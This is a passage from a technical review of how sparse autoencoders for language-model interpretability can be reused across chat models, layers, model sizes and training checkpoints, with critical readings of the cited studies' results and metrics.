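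Part of the difference between the two models comes from sparsity. On ordinary tokens, the frozen Mistral SAE had 126 active latents (its L0). Fine-tuning reduced this to 86, fewer than the native SAE uses, while Qwen's L0 rose from 18 to 28. With the same L0 as the native SAE, Mistral's fine-tuned SAE would probably have come closer to it.

The loss figures are less encouraging. Excluding outliers, the frozen base SAE raised the chat model's loss by 0.10 on Mistral-7B and 0.24 on Qwen. After fine-tuning, the increases were 0.11 and 0.39. The later figures include outliers, but the native SAEs' losses are the same with and without them, and the fine-tuned SAEs reconstruct the outliers almost as well as the native SAEs do. Fine-tuning therefore seems not to have reduced the loss on ordinary tokens in Mistral-7B, and to have increased it in Qwen. Fine-tuning minimises squared error, and training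 on that objective had already produced a native Qwen SAE with good reconstruction but relatively high loss.

### Limits of the five-million-token result

The researchers did not train a native SAE for only 5 million tokens, so the experiment does not show how much of the result depends on starting from the base SAE. It also does not show that a native SAE needs 800 million tokens. SAEs usually improve quickly early in training and slowly later, so a native SAE may pass 65.4% long before the end of its run. The factor of 160 therefore probably overstates the saving in tokens. A fairer test would plot variance explained against training tokens for both SAEs.

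Five million tokens also give rare latents very little training. With 86 active latents per token and about 131,000 in the dictionary, the average latent is active

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000 \times 86}{131{,}000} \approx 3{,}300$$

times during fine-tuning. But some latents are far rarer than average. One that responds to a single token in a million is active about five times, and in a ReLU SAE a latent's weights receive a gradient only when it is active. Such a latent will stay almost exactly as the base model left it, and average scores will hardly register whether it still fits.

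The fine-tuned latents may also be harder to interpret than native ones. The researchers did not examine this and named it as a limitation. They suggested training on chat-formatted text with responses from the chat model as a next step. They left out Gemma v1 2B, the one model on which frozen reuse had failed completely, so it is unknown whether a short fine-tune can fix such a failure.

### Should the extra training use whole conversations?

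SAE training usually joins documents end to end and cuts them into blocks of equal length, so a block can start in the middle of one conversation and continue with an unrelated one. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Training Superior Sparse Autoencoders for Instruct Models* that this suits base models, which were trained on such blocks, but not chat models. Their method, FAST, passes each conversation through the chat model separately, including the special tokens that mark the start and end of each turn.

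FAST shuffles the activations before training the SAE on them, so token order affects training only through the language model, which computes each activation from the preceding tokens. If those tokens belong to another conversation, the activation may differ from any that occurs in normal use.

Li and colleagues compared FAST with two baselines that both used blocks of 2,048 tokens, one from the Pile and the other from the same conversations as FAST. All three had 41 million training tokens. The abstract reports mean squared errors on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct of 0.65 for FAST and 1.51 and 5.20 for the baselines. These are in fact base-2 logarithms of the errors, and they cover only the special tokens. Converting them back, and adding the errors on all tokens from the same layer and SAE type, gives a different picture:

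| Training text | Reported value | Error on special tokens | Error on all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, in blocks | 5.20 | 36.7 | 4.01 |
| Conversations, in blocks | 1.51 | 2.85 | 2.78 |
| Whole conversations (FAST) | 0.65 | 1.57 | 2.62 |

Training on conversations instead of the Pile reduced the error over all tokens by 31%, and keeping the conversations whole reduced it by another 6%. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, however, the SAEs of the same type at layers 18 and 32 did slightly better over all tokens when the conversations were divided into blocks. For ordinary tokens, the choice of text therefore matters much more than how it is divided.

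The special tokens benefited far more from whole conversations, perhaps because of their position. The first few tokens of a text often have outlier norms, as they did in Qwen1.5's chat version. When each conversation is a separate input, its opening marker always comes first, so the SAE trains on many examples of these unusual activations. A block has only one first position, and the token there is often an ordinary word.

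Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to rate how consistent a pattern each latent follows in the five sentences that activated it most. For one SAE on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 27 of 128 latents (21.1%) received one of the two highest ratings with FAST, compared with 13 of 128 (10.2%) with conversations in blocks and 9 of 128 (7.0%) with the Pile. FAST did best for every SAE they rated, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

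Sparsity is a bigger concern. The three methods shared a penalty weight, which does not guarantee the same L0, so some of the differences in error and ratings could come from sparsity. All the rated SAEs use JumpReLU, and in the layer shown in the table, FAST's ReLU SAE has about 1,500 times the error of its JumpReLU SAE. Such a large difference is hard to explain unless the JumpReLU SAE has far more active latents.

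Every SAE in FAST's comparison, including both baselines, started from random weights, so the results are not evidence against starting from a base model's SAE. They support using conversations as training text, which can also be done when fine-tuning a base model's SAE.

McDougall and colleagues made the chat SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 by fine-tuning base SAEs on the chat models' own responses to prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant, two public collections of conversations. They adapted the suite's transcoders and multi-layer models in the same way. The chat responses provide training text that the 2024 experiment lacked, and McDougall and colleagues add that starting from a trained SAE makes the target sparsity easier to reach.

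They justify it by citing earlier Google DeepMind work, which they say shows that moving from a base model to a chat model rarely requires replacing many latents and preserves both reconstruction and interpretability. That work, the July 2024 test, measured reconstruction but not interpretability, so the largest public set of chat SAEs relies partly on an assumption that the cited source did not test.

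### Forgetting and the second SAE

Fine-tuning all of an SAE's weights can make it much worse on the activations it originally fitted. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, measured this with an SAE for layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on educational web pages, then adapted it to chemistry texts, Russian texts or United Nations debates. The language model's weights stayed the same, so they tested only a change of text.

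Their own method, SAE Boost, leaves the old SAE frozen and trains a small second SAE on its reconstruction error. The second SAE reads the same activation $x$ but learns to predict the part that the first one missed:

$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad \hat{e} = W'_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W'_{\text{enc}}\,x + b'_{\text{enc}})$$

The final reconstruction is $\hat{x} + \hat{e}$. The second decoder has no bias term, so when none of its latents are active, it adds zero and the output is the same as the old SAE's. The old latents keep their directions and their activations on every input, so existing descriptions of them remain as accurate as before.

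Koriagin and colleagues gave the second SAE 1,024 latents, with an average of five active per token during training, and compared it with several alternatives. Each method used one billion tokens from the new domain. The two general-text columns show the variance explained on ordinary web pages after adaptation to each domain.

| Method | Chemistry | General text | Russian | General text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
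| No adaptation | 57.1% | 71.9% | 45.5% | 72.0% |
| Fine-tune all weights | 83.7% | 44.8% | 82.9% | 51.7% |
| Second SAE on the error | 71.6% | 71.9% | 72.5% | 71.9% |
| Add 1,024 latents to the old SAE | 72.6% | 71.4% | 74.1% | 70.8% |
| Copy back the 1,024 most changed latents | 59.0% | 71.5% | 50.5% | 70.2% |

Full fine-tuning fits the new domain best by a wide margin, but on general text the chemistry version loses 27 percentage points and its L0 rises from 50 to 95. A researcher who only needs an SAE for the chat model can keep the old one for the base model, so this matters less to them. It is a bigger problem for someone who wants one SAE for both models, or whose fine-tuning text covers only part of what the chat model will read. The 5-million-token run probably caused less forgetting because it was much shorter and used the same general text as the original training, but the researchers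 did not test the fine-tuned SAE on the base model.

The last row of the table comes from a method that fully fine-tunes the SAE, finds the latents that have changed direction most, and copies only those into the original SAE. It recovers little of the gain. Koriagin and colleagues suggest that these latents still carry too much of their original role to represent new features well. Alternatively, fine-tuning may spread the improvement over thousands of small changes, in which case no small group of latents would be enough.

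Adding latents to the old SAE and training only those works about as well as training a second SAE on the old one's error. It explains slightly more of the variance in chemistry and Russian but uses more active latents (71 per token in Russian, against 62 with the second SAE). The main benefit therefore comes from freezing the old latents, and training separately on the error helps less.

The new latents seem to represent missing concepts. One of them tracks hydrogen in chemistry texts, whereas the old latent with the most similar direction tracks personal relationships. Given short descriptions of the latents, a language model also predicted the activity of the new ones somewhat better than that of the old ones, with average scores of 0.75 and 0.67. But the new latents were tested on chemistry texts and the old ones on web pages, so the two scores are not fully comparable.

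Although a second SAE is small, it needs a lot of training data. Koriagin and colleagues report that training it on fewer than 100 million tokens can reduce the variance explained on general text by up to 31%, because poorly trained latents activate where they should not. This interference falls below 1% only after about 200 million tokens, 40 times as many as the Mistral-7B fine-tune used.

The method also depends on the old SAE being roughly right, because it can add directions that the old SAE lacks but cannot turn off old latents that respond wrongly. On the outlier tokens in Mistral-7B's chat version, a few new latents would have had to cancel the combined output of thousands of old ones.

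### Training only the decoder

Another way to preserve the latents is to freeze the encoder and train only the decoder. Each latent then responds to a given activation exactly as before, and only the direction it adds to the reconstruction can change. Training is also simpler because, with $f(x)$ fixed, the reconstruction is linear in the decoder's weights and bias. Minimising the squared error is therefore an ordinary linear regression, which has no poor local minima.

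The fixed encoder also limits what decoder training can repair. L0 depends only on the encoder, so the base SAE that activated far too many latents on the chat version of Gemma v1 2B would still do so after any amount of decoder training. A feature that no existing latent detects also stays undetected. The guarantee applies to activations rather than text, so if a chat model produces a different activation for the same sentence, a different set of latents may respond even though the encoder is the same.

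In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026), Xue, Wang and colleagues use SAEs to steer image-generation models away from harmful pictures. They record a model's activations on a harmful prompt and on a safe rewrite of it, and train an SAE on the difference. The training prompts cover six kinds of harm, such as violence and self-harm. To extend the SAE to sexual content, they freeze the encoder and retrain the decoder on a small number of new examples, with an extra loss term that discourages the decoder from moving too far from what it learned on the first six.

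Without steering, 16.5% of the images that the model FLUX.1 Dev generated from sexual prompts were unsafe. Steering with the original SAE in the middle of the network lowered this only to 16.2%, and retraining the decoder lowered it to 11.8%. Across all seven kinds of harm, retraining reduced the share of unsafe images from 24.3% to 18.9%. When the SAE was nearer the output, retraining reduced unsafe sexual content but increased the overall share of unsafe images from 21.8% to 24.4%.

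These figures show that retraining only the decoder can be useful, but not that it works better than training both halves. Xue and colleagues also moved the SAE between kinds of content within one model, not between models. In a chat model, it would be easy to run both the regression and a full fine-tune of the SAE, and the difference in error would show how much of the mismatch lies in the encoder.

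### Training on the model's predictions

All these methods reduce squared error, but a lower squared error did not bring a lower loss on Qwen1.5. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trains on both. For each batch, he runs the language model once normally and once with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation. The KL divergence measures how far the second set of next-token predictions departs from the first, and the SAE learns to reduce a combined loss:

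$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{MSE} + \alpha\,\text{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL}}$$

The factor $\alpha$ scales the divergence to match the squared error. If the squared error is 50 and the divergence is 0.1, $\alpha$ is 500. Training recalculates $\alpha$ for every batch but treats it as a constant when computing gradients, since otherwise the divergence would cancel out. The combined loss has the same size as the squared error alone, so an existing sparsity penalty keeps roughly the same influence.

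Karvonen used this loss only for the last 25 million of 500 million training tokens, on SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. This short final stage reduced the increase in the language model's loss by 20% to 50%. On Gemma, it did as well as using the combined loss from the beginning at most sparsity levels. With only 20 active latents per token, it did worse and was still improving when training ended.

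Karvonen also froze the SAE's weights and trained only a rank-2 adapter, which changes a weight matrix by adding a matrix built from only two pairs of vectors. This gave more than half the benefit of training all the weights. The original training had apparently found usable latents but left a systematic error in how they affect predictions.

Tests of the latents gave mixed results. ReLU SAEs improved on RAVEL, which tests whether one attribute can be edited without changing others, and on detecting known concepts from single latents. They got worse at removing a misleading cue from a classifier. TopK SAEs changed less, and some of their scores moved in the opposite direction, including a drop on RAVEL. In three of the four SAEs whose weights Karvonen tracked, the decoder changed more than the encoder, so the conditions under which latents activate were usually more stable than what the latents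 output.

Karvonen worked with one version of each model, so the benefit for a base SAE on a chat model can only be extrapolated. If the same 20% to 50% reduction applied to Mistral-7B's chat version, the base SAE would raise the loss on ordinary tokens by 0.05 to 0.08, no more than the native SAE does. The base SAE's larger weakness is its unexplained variance, which might not improve at all. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few Gemma Scope 2 SAEs in this way after training them on squared error.

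*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps the SAE fixed and trains small adapters that change the language model so it works better with the SAE's reconstruction. Karvonen found that fine-tuning the SAE instead gave slightly better results. Changing the model is also a poor fit for most research on chat models, because the researcher would then be studying an altered version of the model they wanted to understand.

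## Can an SAE start from a neighbouring layer or a smaller model?

An SAE can start from a neighbouring layer's SAE. On one small model, 100 to 500 million tokens of further training brought it close to a native SAE trained on a billion tokens. Without that training, the neighbour's SAE fits only partly. To start from a smaller model's SAE, researchers first have to learn a map between the two models' activations, which differ in dimension. The models in these training experiments had at most about a billion parameters, far fewer than most models people want to study.

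### The angle between neighbouring layers

Neighbouring layers resemble each other because each layer adds an update to the residual stream and leaves the rest in place. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2025), in *Group-SAE*, measured the resemblance in three Pythia models by the angle between a token's activations at two layers:

$$d(x_i, x_j) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_j\rVert}$$

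The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 0.5 for perpendicular vectors and 1 for opposite ones. The averages imply that the closest neighbouring layers in the 12-layer Pythia-160M, the first two, are about 0.19 apart, which is an angle of 34 degrees or a cosine of about 0.83. The closest neighbouring layers in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B are roughly 25 to 28 degrees apart.

These updates are larger than the usual description of "small updates to a shared stream" suggests. A layer has to add an update at least 56% as long as the vector itself to turn it by 34 degrees. Moving an SAE to the next layer of a small model therefore changes its input more than moving it to one of Chopra's fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B, where the cosine was at least 0.96. The differences also build up with depth. The two least similar of Pythia-160M's first 11 layers are almost perpendicular, with an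 angular distance of 0.45 (0.5 is perpendicular).

### An unchanged SAE on another layer

Ghilardi and colleagues tested transfer between layers in 2024. They trained an SAE with 6,144 latents for each of Pythia-160M's 12 layers, using a billion tokens of the Pile, and then ran every SAE on every layer without changing the SAEs' weights. Measured by loss recovered, the SAEs worked to some extent on adjacent layers and less well on distant ones. They did better on the layer before their own than on the layer after it.

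Moving an SAE back to an earlier layer works better than moving it forward. A likely reason is that the residual stream accumulates features. A later layer still contains much of what earlier layers wrote, so its SAE has to learn those features along with the new ones. An earlier layer's SAE was not trained on the features that the next layer adds. The angle between the two layers cannot explain the difference, because it is the same in both directions.

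Ghilardi and colleagues concluded that this partial transfer might not be reliable enough for practical use. Loss recovered is a lenient measure for the residual stream, which is another reason to take their warning seriously.

### Warm starts from the layer before or after

The same study also used each layer's SAE as a starting point for training SAEs on the neighbouring layers. A forward warm start gives layer 4 the weights of layer 3's SAE, and a backward warm start gives it the weights of layer 5's. The study trained each of these SAEs for 500 million tokens and measured it every 100 million. Averaged over the layers, both kinds came close to the native SAEs or beat them after 100 million tokens, a tenth of the native SAEs' training. Backward warm starts reconstructed the activations better than forward ones, as the frozen results would suggest.

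To compare layers, Ghilardi and colleagues rescaled the scores. If $S$ is the loss recovered on the target layer, then

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{S_{\text{warm}} - S_{\text{donor}}}{S_{\text{native}} - S_{\text{donor}}}$$

where $S_{\text{donor}}$ is the score of the neighbour's SAE before any further training. A result of 0 means that the training added nothing, 1 means that the warm start caught up with the native SAE, and anything above 1 means that it did better. The layers are numbered from 0 to 11.

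| Target layer | Forward, 100M tokens | Forward, 500M tokens | Backward, 100M tokens | Backward, 500M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.988 | 0.997 |
| 1 | 0.962 | 0.972 | 0.927 | 0.951 |
| 2 | 0.960 | 0.975 | 0.964 | 0.975 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 1.005 | 1.052 | 1.098 |
| 4 | 0.920 | 0.946 | 0.803 | 0.827 |
| 5 | 0.865 | 0.881 | 0.375 | 0.425 |
| 6 | 0.439 | 0.488 | 0.801 | 0.814 |
| 7 | 0.955 | 0.991 | 1.044 | 1.056 |
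| 8 | 0.948 | 0.964 | 0.920 | 0.913 |
| 9 | 0.858 | 0.929 | 1.005 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.944 | 0.981 | 0.939 | 0.976 |
| 11 | 1.003 | 1.006 | – | – |

Layer 6's SAE is good in the forward direction, despite its low score of 0.44 to 0.49. The formula divides by the difference between $S_{\text{donor}}$ and $S_{\text{native}}$, which is very small here because layer 5's SAE already did almost as well on layer 6 as the native SAE before any further training.

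As an invented example, suppose the donor recovers 98.0% of the loss on one layer, the native SAE 99.0% and the warm start 98.5%. The normalised score is 0.5/1.0, or 0.50. On another layer, the donor recovers only 60%, the native SAE again 99.0% and the warm start 98.0%. The normalised score is 38/39, or 0.97, although this warm start is twice as far from its native SAE as the first.

The backward score for layer 5 is low for the same reason, since layer 6's SAE also worked almost unchanged on layer 5. A score above 1, such as the 1.098 for layer 3, could reflect either a large improvement over the native SAE or a tiny one divided by a small gap.

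The 2024 paper describes near-perfect frozen transfer only between layers 5 and 6, but those layers are not unusually close in angle. From the averages in *Group-SAE*, they are about 0.20 apart, as are layers 3 and 4, and layers 0 and 1 are slightly closer.

Without the low score in each direction, the average for both forward and backward warm starts rises from 0.94 after 100 million tokens to between 0.96 and 0.97 after 500 million. Most of the improvement therefore comes in the first 100 million tokens, and the next 400 million add 0.02 to 0.03. The backward SAEs show no advantage on this scale because their donors usually start closer to the native score.

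As in the Mistral-7B experiment, the comparison lacks a native SAE stopped equally early, so it is unclear how much of the result is due to the donor's weights. A warm-started SAE that beats the native one has also had more training in total, because its donor was already trained on a billion tokens. The native SAE might improve as much with another 500 million tokens of training.

### Circuits, human ratings and the last layer

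Ghilardi and colleagues also tested how useful the latents are on three tasks. The model had to choose the right name from two in a sentence, complete a span of years with a later year, and match a verb to its subject. For each prompt, they estimated how much each latent affected the gap between the model's raw scores for the right answer and a wrong one.

They then kept only the most important latents, between 123 and 492 of the 6,144, and set the others to their average values. Faithfulness is the share of the gap that remains:

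$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the gap in the untouched model, $m(C)$ the gap with only the chosen latents, and $m(\varnothing)$ the gap with every latent at its average. With gaps of 3.0, 2.5 and 0.5, faithfulness is 2.0/2.5, or 0.8. A second test, completeness, sets the 4 to 100 most important latents to their averages and leaves the rest alone, so a low score means that the answer depends on those latents.

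On average, both forward and backward warm starts did better than the native SAEs on these tests, and they differed little from each other. A third test estimated how directly the latents push the model towards its answer on 64 handwritten prompts. Forward warm starts scored above the native SAEs and backward ones below, although the backward ones had the better reconstruction.

Human annotators then judged whether latents were interpretable from the tokens that activated them most and the tokens they made more or less likely. They rated 32 random latents for each layer and each kind of SAE and found no significant differences, but a sample of that size can only reveal large differences. If about 70% of the latents are interpretable, a single layer's score has a margin of error of 16 percentage points. Pooling the layers gives around 350 latents for each kind of SAE, enough to detect a difference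 of about 7 points. The ratings are also weak evidence about coverage, because many latents stayed almost the same as the donor's.

Starting from the last layer's SAE calls for more caution. Ghilardi and colleagues matched each latent in a warm-started dictionary to the closest direction in the native one and averaged the cosines. The average fell gradually in deeper layers, then sharply for layer 10 when its SAE started from that of layer 11, the last layer. The same SAE had a normalised score of 0.976, so the difference did not show up in loss recovered.

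A different dictionary is not necessarily worse, since two SAEs trained from different random weights would not match perfectly either. But *Group-SAE* uses a separate SAE for the last layer because reconstruction errors there follow a different pattern. The paper places this layer in the "unembedding space", which the model uses to compute its next-token predictions. Base SAEs applied to chat models also performed worse at the end of the network, in both Llama-3.1-8B and Dream-7B.

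### One SAE for a group of layers

If neighbouring SAEs are nearly interchangeable, a researcher might train one SAE for several layers from the start. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2025) describes a single SAE trained on every layer. The activations at each layer are separate training examples, so 1,000 tokens of text give 12,000 examples in a 12-layer model.

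*Group-SAE* takes a middle course and trains one SAE for each group of similar layers. The grouping starts with every layer on its own and repeatedly merges two groups. At each step, it measures the distance between two groups by their least similar pair of layers and merges the groups for which this distance is smallest. The method then needs a rule for when to stop. For $G$ groups, it computes the average maximum angular distance:

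$$\text{AMAD}(G) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} D_g$$

where $D_g$ is the distance between the two least similar layers in group $g$, or zero if the group has only one layer. The method chooses the smallest number of groups with an AMAD below 0.2. Ghilardi and colleagues picked this threshold because reconstruction error rose faster beyond it in their experiments.

For Pythia-160M, the rule gives six groups: layers 0 and 1, layer 2 alone, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, 7 and 8, and 9 and 10. The AMAD is 0.179, but an AMAD below 0.2 does not mean that every group meets the threshold. Layer 2 contributes a zero to the average, while the five pairs have a mean distance of about 0.21. Layers 7 and 8 are about 0.25 apart, or 45 degrees. The rule gives nine groups for the 23 layers covered in Pythia-410M and six for the 15 covered in Pythia-1B. The largest group in each of these two models has four layers.

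Every SAE in the study is a TopK SAE with 128 active latents per token, trained on one billion tokens. For each token, a group SAE receives the activation from one randomly chosen layer in its group. The training loss is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) instead of the plain squared error, because layers whose activations have larger norms would otherwise dominate training.

Ghilardi and colleagues compared their groups with two alternatives that need the same amount of computation. The first divides the layers into groups of nearly equal size without measuring angles. The second trains a separate, narrower SAE for every layer. Each cell gives the FVU, followed by the percentage by which the reconstruction raises the model's loss.

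| Model | Groups chosen by angle | Groups of equal size | Narrower SAE per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.108, 6.01% | 0.114, 5.40% | 0.115, 7.37% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.138, 5.94% | 0.145, 6.01% | 0.146, 7.10% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.182, 6.43% | 0.189, 6.63% | 0.188, 8.10% |

Grouping layers by angle lowers the FVU only slightly, by less than 0.01 compared with equal groups, and in Pythia-160M the equal groups disturb the model's predictions less. Most of the advantage over the narrower SAEs, at least in the loss, seems to come from sharing one wide SAE between neighbouring layers, regardless of how the layers are grouped.

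Grouping layers reduces quality compared with full-width native SAEs, raising the FVU by about 0.015 and the increase in loss by about 0.62 percentage points in all three models. For Pythia-160M, the FVU is about 0.093 with a native SAE for every layer and 0.108 with six group SAEs, or roughly a sixth more unexplained variance. In return, the method cuts the computation by about half.

Some of that loss may come from having less training data per layer. A group of four layers shares one billion tokens, so each layer supplies only about 250 million activations, while a native SAE trains on a billion from its own layer. Training the larger groups for longer would test whether a shared dictionary can match a native SAE.

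Sharing an SAE across a group of layers seems reasonable, because most latents are active mainly at one layer in the group but also at nearby ones. This spread is wider in the larger models. Ghilardi and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash describe 64 random latents from each SAE, then predict from the descriptions where those latents would be active. The predictions were about as accurate as for native SAEs at the numbers of groups they chose, but became less accurate once the groups included more distant layers.

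All three models are Pythia models trained on the Pile, and the SAEs were trained on text from the same dataset. It is unknown whether the 0.2 threshold suits Gemma, Llama or Qwen. A group SAE also has to be trained from scratch, so the method doesn't help someone who already has a good SAE for one layer and wants to extend it to the next.

### Mapping a smaller model onto a larger one

A smaller model's SAE cannot even accept a larger model's activations. Pythia-70M has activations with 512 entries, and Pythia-160M has activations with 768. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, solve this by learning two affine maps, each a matrix multiplication followed by adding a constant vector. One maps the larger model's activation down to the smaller model's space, and the other maps up:

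$$x_{\text{small}} \approx P_\downarrow x_{\text{large}} + b_\downarrow, \qquad x_{\text{large}} \approx P_\uparrow x_{\text{small}} + b_\uparrow$$

Chen and colleagues run both models on the same text and train the maps to minimise four squared errors. Two measure how far each map's prediction is from the other model's activation. The other two measure how much each model's activation changes when it is mapped to the other model and back. Comparing activations this way requires both models to split text into the same tokens, and Chen and colleagues used pairs from the same family. They fixed a layer in the smaller model and chose the layer in the larger model whose activations correlated best with it.

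To apply the small model's SAE to the large model, one could map each activation down, run the SAE, and map the reconstruction back up. But the encoder and decoder also consist of matrix multiplications and added constants, so the maps can be folded into them. Substituting the downward map into the encoder gives

$$f(x) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(P_\downarrow x + b_\downarrow) + b_{\text{enc}}\big) = \sigma\big((W_{\text{enc}}P_\downarrow)\,x + (W_{\text{enc}}b_\downarrow + b_{\text{enc}})\big)$$

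and applying the upward map to the decoder's output works the same way. The result is an ordinary SAE for the large model with these weights:

$$W'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}P_\downarrow, \qquad b'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}b_\downarrow + b_{\text{enc}}$$
$$W'_{\text{dec}} = P_\uparrow W_{\text{dec}}, \qquad b'_{\text{dec}} = P_\uparrow b_{\text{dec}} + b_\uparrow$$

The number of latents and the function $\sigma$ stay the same. Each latent keeps its index but gets a new direction for detecting its feature and another for writing it back.

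### Why the transferred SAE starts out weak

Chen and colleagues tested the folded SAEs on three pairs of models before any further training. For comparison, the last column gives the increase in the large model's loss when its activations are mapped into the small model's space and back without an SAE.

| Small and large model | FVU, small model | FVU, large model | Loss increase, small model | Loss increase, large model | Round trip without SAE |
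|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 160M | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 Small, Medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

The transferred SAEs leave two to four times as much variance unexplained as they did on the models they were trained on. This is partly because every column of the new decoder is $P_\uparrow$ times a vector from the small model's space, so the columns span at most as many dimensions as that space has, which is 512 of 768 for the Pythia pair. The reconstruction cannot vary in the remaining 256 dimensions, however many latents the SAE has. The encoder is similarly limited, because $P_\downarrow$ discards at least 256 dimensions before any latent can respond to them.

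Chen and colleagues call this only a partial explanation, and the round trips suggest they are right. For the Gemma pair, the round trip adds 0.30 to the loss and the SAE adds 0.50 on its own model, for a total of 0.80, close to the 0.85 that the transferred SAE adds. For GPT-2, the same sum is only 0.12, yet the transferred SAE adds 0.96. Mapping GPT-2 Medium's activations into the smaller space and back barely harms its predictions, so the missing dimensions cannot account for most of the transferred SAE's effect on the loss.

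The maps may preserve information in directions that the small model hardly uses, because the round-trip training rewards any encoding that the upward map can undo. An SAE trained on GPT-2 Small would have no latents for those directions, so its reconstruction would lose that information.

### Training on from the stitched start

The dimension limit no longer applies once training continues, because the weights can then change. The reconstruction error has components in all of the large model's dimensions, and each update can move a decoder direction towards them. The encoder updates likewise depend on the large model's full activations.

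Chen and colleagues trained TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M and GPT-2 Medium, starting some from stitched weights and others from random weights. For Pythia-160M, the stitched SAEs reached around 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than the randomly initialised ones, even counting the computation used to learn the maps. Their latents' directions also changed less during training, as one would expect if the maps had already placed many of them near useful positions. Chen and colleagues did not do this training for the Gemma pair, so at that size only the weak untrained SAE has been tested.

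With the stitched start, latents that were dead (never active) in the small model's SAE tended to stay dead in the large model's, and this drawback was worse in wider SAEs. Chen and colleagues had switched off the extra loss term that normally revives dead latents, to make the computation easier to count. They expect restoring it to help but did not test this.

The maps also transfer some features better than others. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping their structure but changing their content. They called a latent structural if it responded to every version of a sentence and semantic if it responded to only some. For GPT-2, structural latents transferred fairly consistently, as measured by their contributions to next-token predictions in each model, while semantic latents tended to transfer either well or badly. The larger model may use its extra dimensions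 mostly for more specific concepts, which a smaller model's SAE could not supply.

These differences can be large. Chen and colleagues computed a direction in Gemma 2 2B that makes the model answer in a given language, mapped it to Gemma 2 9B, and measured how often the 9B model then answered 163 prompts in that language. With the mapped German direction, the 9B model answered in German 83% of the time, compared with 85% for a direction computed in the 9B model itself. For Greek, the figures were 4% and 87%. For French, they were 69% and 9%, so the 9B model's own directions are not always a reliable standard.

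Languages that are common in OpenWebText generally transferred better. The maps were trained on that collection, which is mostly English and contains few examples of Greek. For the same reason, rare features in an SAE probably start from poorer directions than common ones. Ordinary web text also lacks the special tokens that chat models use. In a smaller test on the chat versions of the two Gemma models, mapped directions for following formatting instructions worked less well, and Chen and colleagues suspect the missing tokens were the cause.

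## Can one SAE follow a model through its training checkpoints?

An SAE can follow a model through training if a researcher briefly retrains it on each new checkpoint. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, each update used at most a twentieth of the tokens used to train the first SAE. Interpreting the resulting series of SAEs is harder than producing it, because each SAE starts with the latents of the one before. A latent may look the same at two checkpoints because the feature persisted in the model, or only because the short training hardly changed the latent. Two other methods avoid this problem but have different ones.

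### A chain of warm starts

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called SAE-Track. The first SAE starts from random weights and trains on the earliest checkpoint, when the language model's weights are still random. Each later SAE starts from the previous one's weights and trains on the next checkpoint's activations. The latents keep their numbers, so latent 500 in the last SAE descends from latent 500 in the first.

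Xu and colleagues' worked example uses Pythia-410M. The first SAE trained on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each and all later ones on 15 million each. Pythia has 154 public checkpoints, and the example uses the first 33, up to training step 22,000, then every fifth one, because features change more slowly late in training.

The main SAE-Track results come from the residual stream at layer 4 of Pythia-410M, with the same analysis repeated at four deeper layers. Further tests covered Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and Stanford's replications of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 Medium. The tests on the 1.4B model covered only layer 3, so the deeper layers of larger models remain untested. Few widely used models would allow such a test, because the developers of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 have not released their intermediate checkpoints. A developer could still run SAE-Track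 during training, since each update needs only the previous SAE and the current checkpoint.

### Small steps between distant checkpoints

The case for warm starts rests on continuity. Xu and colleagues assume that the gradient's length never exceeds some value $G$, and that an activation changes by at most $L$ times the distance the weights move. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by at most $\eta G$, so

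$$\lVert x_t - x_{t-1} \rVert \le L\,\lVert \theta_t - \theta_{t-1} \rVert \le \eta L G$$

where $x_t$ is the activation for a given token after step $t$ and $\theta_t$ the model's weights. A low enough learning rate keeps the change below any chosen limit.

This bound covers one training step, but Pythia's later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and SAE-Track uses only every fifth one. Over $n$ steps the bound grows to $n\eta LG$. If one step can change an activation by at most 0.1% of its length, the bound allows a change of up to 100% over 1,000 steps and 500% over 5,000. The real change is usually much smaller because many updates partly cancel, but the theorem does not guarantee this. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent. Developers normally train language models with Adam, which rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so small gradients do not ensure small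 updates.

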